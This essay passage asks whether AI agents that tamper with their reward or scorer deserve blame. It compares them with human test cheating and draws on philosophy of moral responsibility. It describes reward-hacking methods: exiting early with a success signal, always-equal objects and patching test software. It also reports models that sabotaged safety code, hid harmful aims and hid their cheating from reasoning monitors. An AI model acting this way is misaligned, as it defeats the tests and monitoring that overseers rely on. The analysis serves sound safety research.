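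Counting a trolley as a bed is reward gaming. Changing answer sheets is input tampering, because the marking machine works properly but receives false information. Reprogramming a reward box goes further. It is most like breaking into the testing company and rewriting the answer key, and people would hardly judge that more leniently than changing answer sheets. A side channel that only leaks information is more like an advance copy of the exam, but Jacob and Levitt also count teaching from such a copy as cheating.

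Heinisch's comparison works better as a prediction than as an excuse. People do tamper with their scores, which is a reason to expect an agent to do the same, but we often blame people who do it. Even if tampering is common, that does little to excuse it, because common behaviour can still be wrong.

### Blaming whoever set the target

Another defense of Heinisch's remark is that the fault lies with whoever designed the reward. The best-known case for this is *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, a 1975 essay by the management scholar Steven Kerr. Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but reward them mainly for publishing. Kerr also notes that American soldiers in the Second World War could go home once the war was won, which gave them a reason to win it, whereas those in Vietnam went home after a fixed tour and so had a reason to avoid danger until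 then. He suggests that managers who complain about unmotivated workers should check whether their reward systems encourage something else.

Lynn Stout, a law professor at Cornell, took a similar view of Atlanta. She told Mitchell that the educators seemed to be perfectly good people and that "bad incentives turn good people into bad people". James Wollack, an expert on test security, replied that we expect high ethical standards of the people we trust to teach our children.

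Kerr's argument fits reward gaming well but tampering less well. OpenAI wanted its CoastRunners boat to finish the race but rewarded it for hitting targets, so it would be odd to blame the boat for the result. In a tampering case, the reward box might compute exactly the reward the designer wanted, and an agent could still get more by breaking into it. The designer's mistake is then poor security, which does not excuse the agent.

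A mismatch between the reward and the goal is not always a mistake. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied to Kerr that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and may have good reasons to reward one while hoping for the other. Almost any useful reward leaves something out, so a gap alone doesn't prove that the designer was careless, and it doesn't excuse everyone who exploits it.

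The designer and the agent can also both be to blame, and blaming one doesn't make the other less culpable. Beverly Hall, Atlanta's superintendent, had offered cash bonuses at schools that met their targets. Prosecutors called her the ringleader, which she denied, and she died before she could stand trial. According to Education Week (2018), investigators said that Tamara Cotman, one of the regional directors, had threatened educators' jobs if they didn't raise scores by "any means possible". The court gave directors longer sentences than teachers, but the jury did not accept the defence lawyers' claim that the people below them were merely pawns.

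### What blame requires

Teachers can share the blame because they are the kind of being we can blame, but an AI agent may not be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that a person deserves praise or blame for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. Aristotle already had versions of both conditions, according to the encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility*. He held that the action must originate in the agent, not in an outside force, and that the agent must be aware of what it is doing.

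A program can't do anything other than what its code and inputs determine. If this means it lacks control, the same reasoning would excuse every person whose actions are determined by the laws of nature. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza therefore propose a different kind of control, which *An Analysis of Fischer and Ravizza's View of Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness* describes as compatible with determinism. A person has this "guidance control" if the action comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and responds to reasons. Roughly, the mechanism must recognise a sensible range of reasons, including some moral ones, and be able to act on them.

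AIXI responds very reliably to one kind of reason, which is expected reward. It tampers when tampering brings more reward and works honestly when it doesn't. But if tampering would hurt Bob, that makes no difference to AIXI unless the harm changes how often he presses the button.

Philosophers disagree about whether this would excuse a person. In a 1987 essay, Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator, who grows up to share his father's values and acts on them wholeheartedly. Wolf argues that JoJo isn't responsible for his cruelty, because his upbringing left him unable to see that it is wrong. AIXI's position is more extreme, since its designer wrote its only aim into its definition. Matthew Talbert and others reply that a person who knowingly disregards someone's interests shows contempt for them, and that this is enough for blame even if the person can't see the moral reasons.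 AIXI probably couldn't show contempt in this sense, since it has no attitude to Bob beyond predicting what he will do.

AIXI seems to satisfy the knowledge condition more easily, because it predicts the results of its actions better than any person could. But Heinisch points out that it may have trouble predicting how its actions will affect the agent itself, because AIXI's theory treats the agent as separate from its environment. An agent can also know what it is doing without knowing that anyone objects, since users leave some of their assumptions unstated. It may then have the same excuse as a visitor who unknowingly breaks a local custom.

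Present language models are harder to judge. They have learned from a great deal of human writing about right and wrong and can explain why cheating is wrong, whereas AIXI's formula gives it no reason to care. On one task, o3 could tell METR that its plan for cheating was not what the user intended, so it had the relevant knowledge in some form. That doesn't show it was using that knowledge when it cheated.

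The evidence on whether such models respond to reasons is mixed. Telling o3 not to cheat barely affected its behavior, while giving GPT-5 the option to flag a faulty task greatly reduced its cheating. A model that stops cheating when it has an honest way out may be responding to a moral reason, or only to a cue that its training made important.

A model's training may also make it less to blame. We tend to blame people less if somebody else deliberately instilled the motive they acted on. This can't be a complete excuse, since parents also shape their children's motives. But training can reward cheating thousands of times, and the model has no say in what it learns from.

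P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment* helps to show where Heinisch's argument goes wrong. Strawson separates two reasons for not blaming someone. We may excuse an ordinary adult who didn't know what they were doing or had no real choice, or we may exempt someone altogether, such as a small child, because they aren't yet a suitable target for resentment. Heinisch's comparison with people who game the system offers only a weak excuse. She would have a stronger case if she argued for an exemption. The rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their brains escape blame because they aren't suitable targets for resentment, not because people do similar things.

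The exemption from blame is fairly convincing for AIXI, which has no capacity to respond to moral reasons. It is less convincing for a language model that can discuss those reasons and sometimes seems to act on them. If such systems come to respond to moral reasons reliably, the exemption will no longer apply.

### The responsibility gap

If the agent is exempt, the designer seems the natural person to hold responsible, just as we may blame an engineer for a badly built bridge. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias questioned whether this works for machines that learn. The people who make or operate an ordinary machine are responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. A learning machine changes its own behaviour in use, so its makers and operators may be unable to predict what it will do, even in principle. Matthias concludes that it would then be unjust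 to blame them. But the machine can't take the blame either, so society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

Tampering fits this description only in part. OpenAI's staff could hardly have foreseen that a particular group of agents would attack Hugging Face on a particular day, but people often deserve blame for harm they foresaw only in general terms. An owner who knows their dog bites can be blamed for the next bite without having known who the victim would be. Hutter warned in 2003 that a clever agent might manipulate the people who reward it, and by 2025 METR had documented models that tampered with their scorers. A developer who gives a capable agent a weak scorer today can't easily claim that tampering was unforeseeable.

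A gap in responsibility may still remain when a developer took every reasonable precaution and an agent found a channel that no expert knew about. The law can make a company pay for harm its products cause even if the company did nothing wrong. This decides who pays the victim but leaves open who deserves blame, and in some cases nobody may deserve it.

Responsibility is also spread among many people. One team writes the task, another the scorer and a third the training program, while managers set the deadline. Each may have made a small mistake that would have been harmless on its own. Large organisations have long had this problem, as in Atlanta, and it has little to do with machine learning.

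### Blame as correction

So far, blame has meant something that a wrongdoer deserves, but some philosophers think its main purpose is to change behaviour. J. J. C. Smart defended this view in his 1961 essay *Free-Will, Praise and Blame*, using the example of a schoolboy who hasn't done his homework. There is no point in blaming the boy if he failed because he isn't clever enough, but if he was lazy, blame may make him work harder next time. On this view, it doesn't matter whether he could have done otherwise in some deeper sense.

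On this view, an AI agent might be a suitable target for blame even if it deserves none. AIXI would change its behaviour in response to a credible threat of lower reward. Similarly, a bad score during training makes a neural network less likely to repeat an action. Strawson objected that such accounts leave out what makes blame different from management. When we resent someone, we treat them as a person who owed us better, whereas we can train or restrain a dog without thinking it owed us anything. Lowering a network's reward looks more like training a dog than resenting a person.

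Even as a method of correction, punishment reaches only the tampering that somebody detects. Jacob and Levitt found that a teacher who avoided changing long runs of answers was much harder to catch, so a penalty aimed at obvious patterns may mainly teach people to cheat more carefully. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) similarly found that when they penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning but often went on cheating.

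If blame is meant to prevent harm, it should fall where it prevents the most. That will often be on the developer, who can repair the scorer for every future agent. Penalising the agent may also help, depending on what it learns from the penalty.

### Telling a model that the exploit is allowed

One experiment suggests that it matters a great deal whether a model learns to exploit its scorer as something forbidden or something allowed. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere started with a model that had learned to predict text but had not yet had safety training. They taught it ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its instructions or through further training on documents describing them. Then they used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own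 training, chosen because the tricks would work on them.

One trick was to end the program with a success signal before the tests could run. Another was to return an object that compared as equal to anything the test checked it against. A third was to change the testing software so that it reported every test as passed. Most of these methods are reward-function tampering. The model learned to use them, as the researchers expected.

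But it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, including a tool to detect this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of cases. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned privately in roughly half of its answers about how to appear well-behaved while hiding harmful aims. It cooperated with imaginary criminals, too. These problems appeared at about the point in training when the model learned to cheat.

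After ordinary safety training based on conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Safety training on a wider range of situations worked better, and so did preventing the cheating in the first place.

The most surprising remedy was to add a line to the model's instructions during reinforcement learning saying that cheating was acceptable, for example because it would help the researchers understand the training tasks. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. The researchers call this "inoculation prompting", and Anthropic says it has started using it to train Claude.

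The researchers attribute this to human-written text, which they say links cheating with other bad behaviour. A model rewarded for cheating may therefore learn to act like a character who cheats, and who also lies and sabotages. Permission to cheat breaks the link, just as bluffing in a party game doesn't make someone a liar. Anthropic compares a model that cheats without permission to Edmund in *King Lear*, whom society calls "base" because of his illegitimate birth and who then sets out to live up to the name.

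The result doesn't show whether a model deserves blame. A person might also behave worse after being labelled a cheat, and could still be responsible for that behaviour. Permission doesn't make tampering harmless either, because a model that cheats on nearly every task is of little use for those tasks. The set-up was also partly artificial, because the researchers made sure the model knew the tricks and chose tasks where the tricks would work.

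The experiment does matter for the view of blame as correction. The harm seems to have come from rewarding an act that was also forbidden, which is close to Kerr's folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another. Calling the act wrong while continuing to reward it may be worse than saying nothing. A developer who can't yet close a loophole may do better to tell the model that using it is allowed, and then close it as soon as possible.

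### Courts for agents

The Hugging Face incident led in 2026 to an argument that tampering should be treated as a problem of institutional design. The argument includes Kerr's point that an agent that tampers has found a way to get more of exactly what its training rewards. People who repair one flaw at a time will fall behind as agents get better at searching for the next, and they can't list in advance every method they would object to. In that incident, though, any competent judge could have said that breaking into another company was wrong, and the scoring process had no way to take that judgement into account. Agents with impossible tasks also had no proper way to report them.

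Atlanta had a similar gap. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, area superintendents silenced whistle-blowers and rewarded educators who met their targets. A teacher who thought a target was unreachable had little to gain by saying so.

The proposed remedy borrows from the law. An agent could appeal at any point by claiming that the task is impossible or the scorer is wrong. It would have to attach checkable evidence, such as proof that a file it needs is missing. A judge separate from the scorer would decide the appeal and pass difficult cases to slower and more expensive judges, with a person at the top. After finishing a task, the agent would also report any cheating and earn a separate reward for the accuracy of that report. Comparing this confession with the scorer's report would show where one of them had missed something.

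An agent might flood such a system with false appeals, since it has nothing to lose on a task it expects to fail. To discourage this, the agent would have to state the probability $p$ that its appeal will succeed, and would pay a penalty of

$$(p-o)^2$$

where $o$ is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose the true chance is 20 percent. An agent that claims 90 percent pays 0.65 on average, while one that honestly says 20 percent pays 0.16. No other answer does better than the honest one. An agent could still avoid the penalty by never appealing, so the designers would also have to plant some impossible tasks and penalise an agent that doesn't report them.

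The English hospitals also support the proposal's use of random checks. Auditors made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 and found reporting errors at 19 of them and deliberate misreporting at three. A Soviet example supports the proposal's call for independence. Bevan and Hood note that Soviet supervisors depended on the same figures as the factories they supervised, so they ignored gaming or even encouraged it. A judge model that is rewarded when the agent scores well would have the same incentive to ignore gaming.

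The system could operate without settling whether an agent deserves blame. A finding that the agent cheated would help with training and with repairing the scorer, whether or not the agent is a moral being. This is an advantage while nobody knows whether AI systems meet the conditions for blame.

The proposal is still speculative. Judges trained on similar data may share the same blind spots, and someone has to trust the last judge in the chain. An agent could also learn to write persuasive appeals instead of true ones. The court is also a set of programs on computers, so an agent that can forge a judge's messages or falsify the evidence can tamper with the court much as it could with a reward box.
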